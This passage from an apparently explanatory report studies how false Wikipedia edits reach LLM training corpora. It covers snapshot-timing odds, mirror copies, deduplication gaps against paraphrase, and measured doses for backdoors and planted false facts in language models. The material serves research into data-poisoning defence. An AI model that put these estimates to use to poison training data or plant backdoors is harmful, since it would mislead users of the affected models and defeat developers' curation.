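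Wikimedia has since stopped producing mid-month snapshots. It made the decision on January 12, 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The run due on January 20 never started, and one user complained that the unannounced change had broken their tools. The change was part of a move to a new export system that Wikimedia considers more stable. It was apparently not a response to the paper, as nobody in the discussion mentioned poisoning.

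According to a reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, the 1st of the month is now the only date for the database files that accompany the article text. On its downloads page, Wikimedia also describes its snapshots as monthly.

The new system produces its files from a stored table of page content, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The 6.5% estimate comes from the older process, so it may not apply to the new files. However, the older process still exists, and a developer wrote in the discussion about monthly snapshots that there was no plan to remove the older process's file of current articles.

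Dropping the mid-month snapshot makes a short-lived edit less likely to get in by chance. An edit that stays up for a week now has about a 23% chance of being in a snapshot, down from about 46% when there were two a month. The change makes little difference to a frontrunner aiming at one particular snapshot, who still knows its date.

Some developers may use other files, such as Wikimedia Enterprise's free monthly or paid daily snapshots. If a developer trains on a daily snapshot and doesn't announce the date in advance, an outsider can't tell which day to aim for. An edit that lasts all year will be in the file whichever day the developer chooses.

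### Lasting until the snapshot

Someone who can keep an edit in place doesn't need to predict anything. If a developer picks one snapshot at random from a year, the chance that it contains an edit that was live for L days of that year is about:

P(included) ≈ L / 365

An edit that lasts 17 days has a 17/365 chance, or about 5%, of appearing in the snapshot a developer uses. This assumes that the edit was equally likely to begin on any day of the year, and that the developer's choice of snapshot has nothing to do with the edit.

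| Time live | Chance of being in one random snapshot from a year | Average number of monthly snapshots containing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 17 days | 4.7% | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 50% | 6 |
| 1 year | Almost 100% | 12 |
| 10 years | Almost 100% in each year | 120 |

When an edit's dates are known, its chance of being in a randomly chosen monthly snapshot depends on whether it was live on the first of a month. A 17-day edit that was live on one such date is in one of the year's 12 snapshots, so its chance is about 8%. A 17-day edit that began on the 2nd is in none of them.

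The account 4hgoat's rewrite of Amish Shah's article lasted from September 21 to October 8, 2026, so it would have been live for a snapshot taken on October 1. Mantzarlis writes that the changes stayed up "in some form", so the exact wording that day is uncertain. By then 4hgoat had also added that Shah had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primary. A developer who used the October snapshot would probably get some version of the slanted text. The September snapshot would have the article from before the rewrite, and the November snapshot would have the restored wording unless someone changed it again.

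When an edit lasts longer than a year, L/365 is greater than 1 and no longer works as a probability. If a developer trains a new model each year on a fresh snapshot, L/365 is instead roughly the number of those models whose training data includes the edit. A sentence that lasts five years gets into about five of them. Other developers will also get it if they use any snapshot from those five years. A 17-day edit can reach only the developers who use the one snapshot that contains it.

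Frontrunning a single monthly snapshot has about a 0.5% chance of success, because the edit has an estimated 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot and the developer has a 1 in 12 chance of picking that snapshot. According to the formula, an edit made at a random time has the same chance if it lasts two days. Frontrunning every snapshot for a year raises the chance to 6.5%, the same as for a single edit that lasts 24 days.

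This comparison somewhat understates the threat from frontrunning. The 6.5% figure is a cautious estimate, and a frontrunner might learn which snapshot a developer planned to use. Many developers could also reuse the same snapshot, so one well-timed edit might spread widely. Still, the comparison shows that an edit doesn't have to survive long to have the same chance of entering a snapshot as a well-timed one. Surviving at all is the hard part, since half of the reverts in Carlini and colleagues' data came within five minutes.

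### A few survivors account for most of the exposure

A few long-lived edits can put more false text into snapshots than a much larger number of short-lived ones. Kumar and colleagues found that 92% of hoax articles were flagged within a day and about 1% lasted more than a year, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of flagging.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hoaxes, editors flag 920 within a day, and ten last more than a year. A developer takes one snapshot of Wikipedia at a random time each year. If each of the 920 hoaxes stays up for two days in total, together they would account for about five appearances in the developer's snapshots. The ten that last more than a year would account for at least ten.

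One of the best-known long-lived hoaxes was an English Wikipedia article about "Jar'Edo Wens", a supposed Aboriginal Australian god. It went undetected for almost ten years, and by the time editors exposed it in 2015, at least one nonfiction book had presented the god as real. At the current rate of one snapshot a month, an article that lasted that long would be in nearly 120 snapshots. Another hoax article, about a "Bicholim conflict", spent about five years with "good article" status, which editors award for quality after a review.

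New hoaxes may be less likely to last as long as the old ones did. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, examined 190 known hoaxes and found that most dated from 2005 to 2007. The number fell from 2008 onward, soon after volunteers began checking new articles systematically. But these checks apply to new articles, and the earthquake sentence would be a change to an existing one. The removal of critical research from AGRA's article came long after the checks began and lasted at least four years.

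### Which approach sockpuppets resemble

Known sockpuppet networks have mostly tried to make their edits last. The accounts promoting David Woodard made dozens of harmless edits before adding an article, and Zhemao invented supportive colleagues. The accounts linked to Portland's alleged contractor buried criticism under favourable material. Someone who needed an edit to last only a few minutes would not need to do this work.

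The 4hgoat accounts were less patient, but they don't look like frontrunners either. They posted the main rewrite ten days before the October snapshot, which gave other editors plenty of time to revert it. A frontrunner would have waited until closer to the snapshot. The election explains the timing much better, and the text probably ended up in the snapshot by accident.

Hoaxers also seem to pay attention to readers. Elebiary and Ciampaglia took 83 hoaxes and compared traffic in the week before and the week after each one's creation to the articles it linked to. They did the same for genuine articles created on the same days. The hoaxes tended to follow a larger rise in interest in their subjects than the genuine articles did. Someone writing only for a snapshot would have little reason to choose a subject that people were already looking up.

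This is much better evidence about what sockpuppets usually do than about whether anyone has tried frontrunning. A false sentence that appears shortly before a snapshot and disappears ten minutes later looks like ordinary vandalism in an article's history. The volunteer who reverts it has little reason to investigate and may not know that a snapshot was under way. A sockpuppet network that keeps text in place for years leaves a much longer record, but its edits can get into every snapshot taken before anyone finds them.

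## Which copies of Wikipedia reach training data, and how much they count

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used a March 2023 snapshot of Wikipedia for its Olmo 3 models, according to their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). That month, the article on AGRA was still missing the research that Portland's alleged contractor had removed. The snapshot does not include the 4hgoat accounts' election edits, which they made more than three years later.

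Wikipedia's text also gets into corpora through crawled web pages, sites that copy it, translations, and questions and rewrites that language models generate. The claim that an earthquake caused the Kelverton collapse could therefore appear in a corpus several times, in different wordings and from different dates.

### Old versions and mirror sites

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) investigated in *Dated Data* which versions of Wikipedia various models had learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the opening of each version. Models usually predict text better if they have trained on it, so the month a model predicts best roughly indicates which versions it learned from. The researchers also searched the training corpora for copies of the articles and matched each copy to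 the month it most resembled.

The open corpus RedPajama included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents found in it were older versions. Most came from Common Crawl, whose new releases still contain many old pages. A model trained on RedPajama was best at predicting versions from around mid-2019.

Wikipedia's text can still enter a training corpus when the site's own web address is excluded. The developers of RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages, left out wikipedia.org so they could add a curated copy separately. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, because mirror sites had republished them. If a mirror copied the Kelverton article while it contained the false sentence blaming an earthquake, that sentence could remain on the mirror long after a volunteer had fixed the original.

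Old copies can also hinder an attacker. If the earthquake sentence is recent, most copies of the article predate it and still give the concrete as the cause. This is less of a problem for a sentence that has been in the article for eight years. However, the study covered heavily edited articles and corpora from 2023 or earlier, and an article about a small town's dam probably has fewer copies of any age.

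### Rival encyclopedias and circular sourcing

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025. Within days, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles for *What did Elon change?* and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of the articles collected, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. These had an average similarity score of 0.90 with their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the rest. The scores measure similarity in meaning, so 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words were the same.

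Some passages were identical, including a few in articles that didn't credit Wikipedia. The article on an Indian power station reproduced a mistake in the original, "Commissioned on 1996". A false date could be copied just as easily, and correcting it on Wikipedia wouldn't correct the copies on Grokipedia or Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned Russian alternative to Wikipedia. Any crawler that collects such sites can pick up those copies.

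At its launch, Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia versions of those articles received 69% of English Wikipedia's page views. An article about a candidate in a close election was therefore more likely to have a copy on Grokipedia than one about an obscure dam. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia's articles on elected officials and controversial subjects were less similar to Wikipedia's than its other articles were, so slanted text about a candidate may be less likely to be copied unchanged.

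Sometimes a copy helps to keep the original claim on Wikipedia. In circular sourcing, a publication copies a claim from Wikipedia, and an editor then cites that publication as evidence for the claim. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Eric Randall, The New Yorker, 2014) describes a well-known case. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. The name spread to British newspapers, a university press book and hundreds of websites, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 Telegraph piece as the source for the name.

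An editor who wanted to delete the name now had to dispute a national newspaper's report. In a language model's training data, the newspaper article is also another document that repeats the claim, with no sign that the claim came from Wikipedia. If an engineering magazine copied the Kelverton article for an anniversary piece, a corpus could contain two apparently independent accounts of the earthquake.

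### Text that models make from Wikipedia

The developers of Olmo 3 also had another language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers about passages from Wikipedia. The resulting dataset supplied 3.0 billion tokens (words and parts of words), or 3% of midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining. The main stage used only 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, so Olmo 3 trained on more text from the question dataset than from the encyclopedia articles.

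A model given the false version of the Kelverton article could write the question "What caused the dam to collapse?" and the answer "An earthquake". That question is much closer to what someone might ask a chatbot than the original sentence is.

Machine translation can spread a claim into other languages. The dataset in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) contains English web text translated into 36 languages. If the English text included a mirror of the Kelverton article, the earthquake claim could appear in languages whose Wikipedia editions have no article on the dam for editors to watch.

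Developers also use language models to rewrite web pages as training data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments that mixed educational web pages with versions of the same pages rewritten as FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical text. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model partly on synthetic text based on web pages. This text and filtered web pages together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

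### How much weight Wikipedia gets

The number of times a model trains on a dataset depends on the dataset's size and its share of the training mix. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses this calculation when mixing a small dataset with web text:

Passes = (dataset's share of the mix × total training tokens) / tokens in the dataset

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, of which 3%, or about 9 billion, came from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia contained only about 3 billion tokens, so the model went through it roughly three times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives 3.4, probably because the other figures are rounded. The model went through the filtered Common Crawl pages only 0.44 times, so on average it saw a sentence from Wikipedia nearly eight times as often as one from those pages.

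Other early datasets also repeated Wikipedia. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, included English Wikipedia three times. Meta trained its model in *LLaMA* (2023) on 2.45 passes through Wikipedia data in 20 languages.

Corpora have since grown much faster than Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of all the documents that the developers of Olmo 3 collected for its corpus, Dolma 3. In the mix used for the main stage of training, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 0.04%. The collected pool contained 3.69 billion tokens from these two sites, so training used only about two thirds of that text and didn't repeat it overall.

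| Training data | Wikipedia's share | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2021) | 1.53% | 3 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Common Pile, final stage (2025) | 15.32% (all Wikimedia text) | 0.4 |
| Olmo 3, main stage (2025) | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining (2025) | 3% (questions based on Wikipedia) | 0.71 |

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, write that most corpora weight Wikipedia more heavily than web text. This is true of the three older datasets in the table, but Wikipedia's advantage in Olmo 3's main stage was small. Wikipedia got 0.68 passes and ordinary web pages averaged 0.55, while a collection of mathematical web pages got about 4.5. The developers also repeated web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times. A high-scoring mirror of the Kelverton article could therefore count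 for more than the article itself.

Other developers besides Pleias also save Wikipedia for later in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists it among the high-quality sources for midtraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names Wikipedia as an example of the data that dominates the model's second training phase. NVIDIA switched the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra to a higher-quality data mix after about 75% of pretraining.

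A source can make up a large share of a late training stage without being repeated much. According to *The Common Pile v0.1*, Wikimedia text was 15.32% of the final stage for one version of the Comma model, but that stage was only 37.7 billion tokens long and included just 40% of the available Wikimedia text. A false sentence in one article was therefore more likely to be left out of that stage than to appear in it.

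### Why deduplication leaves paraphrases

Deduplication removes some of these copies. Dolma 3's developers began by calculating a digital fingerprint of each web page's text and removing pages with identical fingerprints. This eliminated 67% of the pages. However, changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, so a second step looked for pages that were nearly identical. It used a measure called Jaccard similarity, which compares the short sequences of text in two documents:

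Similarity = sequences found in both documents / distinct sequences found in either

A third step removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, while keeping at least one copy of each.

These methods compare wording and don't check which version is true. If two copies of a long article differ only in the cause of the Kelverton collapse, the second step is likely to treat them as duplicates and keep one. Dolma 3 kept the most recently crawled copy. That helps if this copy is a corrected article, but it could also be an outdated mirror crawled after the correction.

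Paraphrases are much harder to catch. A writer could paraphrase "The Kelverton dam collapsed in 1974 after an earthquake cracked its foundations" as "In 1974 an earthquake damaged the base of Kelverton's dam, which then gave way." Both sentences attribute the collapse to an earthquake, but they share no three-word sequence, so a program that looks for matching text has almost nothing to match.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods find differently worded versions of coding problems. Developers use similar text matching to remove test questions from training data, so that a model can't score well by having seen the answers. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent problems the researchers had found. The method closest to Dolma 3's second step, combined with a search for shared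 13-word sequences, removed 0.09% of these problems for one coding test and none for another.

Those percentages may not apply to encyclopedia articles, because the researchers counted two problems as equivalent if solving one was enough to solve the other. That is a looser standard than stating the same fact in different words. But the reason for the failure also applies to the earthquake sentence, because duplicates of either kind can have little text in common.

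Deduplication can miss even plain copies. Cheng and colleagues found exact duplicates of Wikipedia articles in RedPajama, and two documents in another corpus that differed only in their spacing. Dolma 3's deduplication is newer and more aggressive, so it probably catches more of these, but it still relies on matching text.

### The chance that an edit gets through

In full, the formula that Graf and colleagues use for text that an outsider adds to a web page is:

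P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given". A page is "injectable" if an outsider can add text to it, and the text is "captured" if the crawler and extraction program collect it.

With the rates for website comments given earlier, the calculation is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Out of 100,000 web pages, about 3,400 would have comments. Planted comments would remain in the extracted text of about 2,440 of these, and about 134 of those pages would pass the filters. Only 28.8% of the pages passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality test. Pages with planted comments passed at about the same rate as pages with ordinary ones, so the planted text apparently didn't cause the rejections.

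The first term is probably too high for someone who wants to post without registering. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the result from 0.13% to about 0.03%, assuming they passed the later steps at the same rate. The researchers also posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators deleting comments or spam filters blocking them.

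The same reasoning can also apply to a Wikipedia edit, but the evidence is less direct. This table follows an edit to an English article through the main stage of a corpus built like Dolma 3. It covers only the official snapshot, not mirrors or other copies.

| Step | Chance | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can edit the article | About 100% | Assumed, because most articles are open |
| The developer's snapshot contains the edit | 0.54% for one frontrunning attempt; 4.7% if live for 17 days; almost 100% if live all year | Calculated; the frontrunning figure uses measured revert times |
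| Text extraction keeps the sentence | About 100% | Assumed for a sentence in the main text |
| Filters keep the article | About 100% | Assumed for an article of ordinary length |
| The final mix includes the sentence | 68% | Calculated from measured token counts, assuming even sampling without repeats |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a chance of about 0.37% for one attempt at frontrunning, 3% for an edit that lasts 17 days and 68% for one that lasts all year. The assumption about filters seems reasonable because the only filter that *Olmo 3* describes for its Wikipedia text removes documents of 25 words or fewer. Extraction is less certain for anything outside the main text, such as a false date in a summary box.

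The 68% figure isn't directly comparable with 0.13%, because it applies only to an edit that has already survived for a year. If a web comment is also already on its page when someone copies the page, it has about a 4% chance of getting into the corpus (0.719 × 0.055), compared with 68% for the edit. The edit's chance is higher because developers filter ordinary web pages heavily but mostly accept Wikipedia as it is.

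Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would exceed Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. This matters to someone trying to spread a message across the whole web, who can succeed even if most attempts fail. An attacker would have to try about 74,000 pages to get 100 comments into a corpus at that rate. Someone who only wants to change the stated cause of one dam collapse may find a single lasting Wikipedia edit more useful.

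### What survives rewriting

The formula doesn't account for rewriting by another model, which Graf and colleagues tested separately. They planted text in web pages that had already passed the filters, split the pages into paragraphs, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Another model then checked whether the rewritten pages still contained the planted claims.

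Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. The paper's training experiments also used this kind of belief manipulation. Backdoors survived much less often. In a test of text meant to make a model give harmful answers after a trigger phrase, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Strings of random characters almost always disappeared. The rewriting model tended to keep a passage's meaning and discard odd text that added nothing to it.

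If developers replace the original page with a rewrite, a false claim with a survival rate of 65.3% is about a third less likely to reach the corpus. But if they keep the original and add a rewrite, the corpus contains an average of 1.65 versions of the claim instead of one. Adding several rewrites could increase that number, although the study didn't measure how well claims survive in formats such as tables and FAQs.

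The earthquake sentence might be more likely to survive rewriting than the claims in this test, because it would already be in Wikipedia's style. But it might also be less likely to survive, because it makes a factual claim about the cause of the collapse, while the planted claims were mostly opinions about well-known brands. A model trained on other text about the poor concrete might correct the sentence while rewriting it, which Graf and colleagues did not test.

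## How much false text it takes to change what a model says

A false claim that gets through curation may still not change what the model says. Researchers have measured how much planted text this takes, either as a share of all the training data (the rate) or as a number of documents or tokens (the count). A few hundred Wikipedia edits are a tiny share of a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, but their count is not far below counts that have changed small models in experiments.

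### How a model learns a fact

A single occurrence of the sentence "The Kelverton dam collapsed after an earthquake" in training usually has only a small effect on the model, and training on other text can undo it. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who found that facts injected during pretraining fade as training continues. A claim is more likely to last if it appears again before the effect of the previous occurrence has gone.

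Varying the wording of a false claim also helps a model learn it. A model that sees the same sentence fifty times may learn only to reproduce that sentence, so it may not repeat the claim when a question is worded differently. Fifty differently worded sentences all link the collapse to an earthquake, and each one strengthens that link. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, therefore wrote each false claim in several styles, including encyclopedia text, news, social media captions and forum posts. One claim was that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. In the forum version, a coach described teaching beginners how to handle the ball.

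Churina and colleagues measured what a model "believed" by comparing the probabilities it gave to a true and a false answer:

Preference = log P(true answer | prompt) − log P(false answer | prompt)

Suppose a model completes "the dam collapsed because of" with "poor concrete", the true cause, 6% of the time and "an earthquake" 2% of the time. Its preference is log(0.06/0.02), or about 1.1, and a positive number means that the true answer is more likely than the false one. If training on false text changes the two figures to 3% and 6%, the preference falls to about −0.7. This measure can detect a change long before a user would notice one. However, it compares only two answers, and a model that is more likely to produce "an earthquake" than "poor concrete" might still answer a user's question with "flooding".

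### The first experiments used large doses

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether text planted in pretraining data could still affect a model after it was turned into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million, or 0.1%, were planted.

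To test belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual comparisons, they always promoted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The planted documents were short dialogues in which a user asked for a comparison and an assistant gave the chosen answer. The researchers used 40 questions about each pair for training and another ten for testing.

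They then trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, none of which contained planted text. The poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, a 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller.

If each model received all 100 comparisons in equal shares, the 0.1% dose came to about 1 million tokens per comparison, or 0.001% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested lower total doses only with a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The backdoor still worked at a total dose of 0.001%, but that doesn't show that a false fact would work at that dose.

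The researchers argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo model's data, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia into a snapshot. Multiplying the two gives nearly 0.3%. The argument no longer works for a corpus like Olmo 3's, because Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only about 0.04% of its main training stage. Even rewriting every article would fall short of 0.1%.

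In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested a lower total dose by planting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where part of the team works, puts the dose at 0.001% of the training data.

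In the study, according to Tian and Rizoiu, clinicians judged whether passages written by the models were harmful, without knowing which model had written them. This is closer to ordinary use than comparing two probabilities. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes a poisoning study, apparently the same one, in which corrupted models still did well on common benchmarks. A developer who relied on those benchmarks could miss the problem.

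### Why 250 documents were enough for a backdoor

All of these doses are rates, so reaching them takes more planted text as corpora grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to plant more documents in larger corpora in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data for each. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models got more data. The researchers repeated every combination three times and trained 72 models in all.

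Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack still worked even though this share was more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which varied the amount of clean text without changing the size of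 the model.

The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data for a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The model needed more planted examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. After they stopped planting text, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training gradually weakened this backdoor.

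Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they left open whether other behaviours need the same amount of data. False facts may work differently, because true statements compete with them. Doubling the clean text in a corpus adds nothing that contradicts a backdoor, but it could double the number of documents that give the real cause of the Kelverton collapse.

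### Preferences at lower doses

Graf and colleagues tested several amounts of text that favoured one company over another. Their five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The largest trained on about 52 billion tokens, of which about 520,000 were planted at a rate of 0.001%. Each poisoned model was trained on planted text about only one pair of companies. For each pair, the researchers used 40 written examples in training and 20 others for testing.

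Without planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of comparisons, close to chance. With planted text at a rate of 0.001%, this rose to 63.7%, an increase of 11.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, the increase over a clean model was only 2.3 points. The table gives the increases at the lowest and highest doses.

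| Model size | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

For the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference to what remained after tuning.

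These results also give some evidence on whether the rate or the number of planted tokens matters more for preferences. The larger models trained on more data, so some of them received about as many planted tokens as a smaller model did at ten times the rate. The next table pairs these models, with the number of planted tokens calculated from model size.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
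| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.3 million | 65 million at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 |

If only the rate mattered, the smaller models should have shifted much more than the larger ones. They did in one of the four comparisons, but the difference was less than two points in the other three. This is weak evidence that count predicts the shift better than rate does. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of diluting the planted text. The effect also seems to level off at around 20 points, so the last two rows would look similar whether count or rate mattered.

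### Why tuning weakened the effect more in larger models

At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after instruction tuning and the largest kept about 14%. At least two explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. All five models were tuned on the same examples, so the tuning could have changed the larger models more.

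The other possible explanation is that larger models are better at telling contexts apart. A small model might learn to favour Boeing in general, while a large one might learn to do so only in the kind of text where the planted claims appeared. Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the format of the planted text and the tuned models in a chat format. Their results for text without speaker labels fit this explanation. The largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points before tuning but was 0.3 points below a clean model's afterwards, whereas the smallest model kept 9.0 points of its 17.7-point rise.

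If tuning overwrote the preference, it is gone, but if the model only stopped showing it in chats, it could return when someone asks for text that resembles the planted passages. Testing the tuned models in the original format would help show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear whether larger models always lose more of a planted belief during later training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relationship to size. Their planted dialogues imitated the formats of several chatbots, which might have helped the beliefs carry over into chat. Wikipedia's prose is closer to Graf and colleagues' unlabelled text, the format that left almost no trace in the two largest models.

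### False statements against true ones

The claims about companies in these tests were mostly matters of opinion. When a claim is factually false, the training data usually also contains true statements that contradict it, and two studies controlled the proportion of each. Both studies took models that had finished pretraining and trained them further.

Churina and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The additional training text consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, such as the year the First World War ended. It came to at most 12 million tokens, or about 236,000 per fact. The researchers varied the share of statements that were false:

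| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

When the training data contained equal numbers of true and false statements, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, presumably because they had already learned the right answers in their original training. With more false statements, the share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. A model's answers also tended to change suddenly after staying the same through much of the training.

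False claims learned in English also reduced the number of correct answers in Russian. However, the Russian answers were more often unclear than false, so a claim planted in one language edition may affect users of another language less.

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In their tests of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each country's capital. With 500 false statements, both models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, they preferred it every time.

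The models' correct answers were less secure than the 500-statement result suggests. Where the smaller model still got the capital right, its average preference for the true answer had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. These answers would have passed a simple test, but a little more false text might have changed them.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether models used the false facts in decisions. In a game with eight cards, each naming a city, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was among four named cities. A fixed program used the answers to choose a card. After training on 1,000 false statements, eight models with up to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. In the game, the false training led to the false capital's card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than matching true training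 did. Correct choices fell by more, between 3.3 and 26.4 points, because contradictory answers sometimes led to a third city. Direct tests can therefore overstate how widely a model applies a false fact and miss other errors the fact causes.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

A corpus contains far more true statements about some subjects than others. Suppose 100,000 documents give 1918 as the year the First World War ended, while 40 say that poor concrete caused the Kelverton dam collapse. Adding 163 false documents about each would make 0.16% of the statements about the war's end date false, but 80% of those about the cause of the collapse. In the two studies above, false statements had little effect at a share of 10%, but models usually favored them at 68% or more.

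By this reasoning, obscure facts should be much easier to change. A model has also probably learned them less well, which should make them easier still to override. A pure invention such as Zhemao's silver mine might only need to be repeated often enough for a model to learn it.

Churina and colleagues found, apparently to the contrary, that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones or facts tied to a particular time. But their experiment used the same proportion of true and false statements for every fact, whereas a real corpus would keep adding true statements about the common ones. A model may also start with a stronger preference for a well-known answer, so that preference has further to fall. The result is a reason not to assume that a model's familiarity with a fact protects that fact from false text, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a famous fact has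 thousands of times more support than an obscure one.

### What remains after more training

A false story can persist even when its details do not. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, according to their appendix) on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 4,500 of 256,000 tokens, or 1.76%.

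The researchers asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number of arrests as 183, while others gave it as 13 or 133. In a single run with just 25 false passages, six of 12 answers included the claim.

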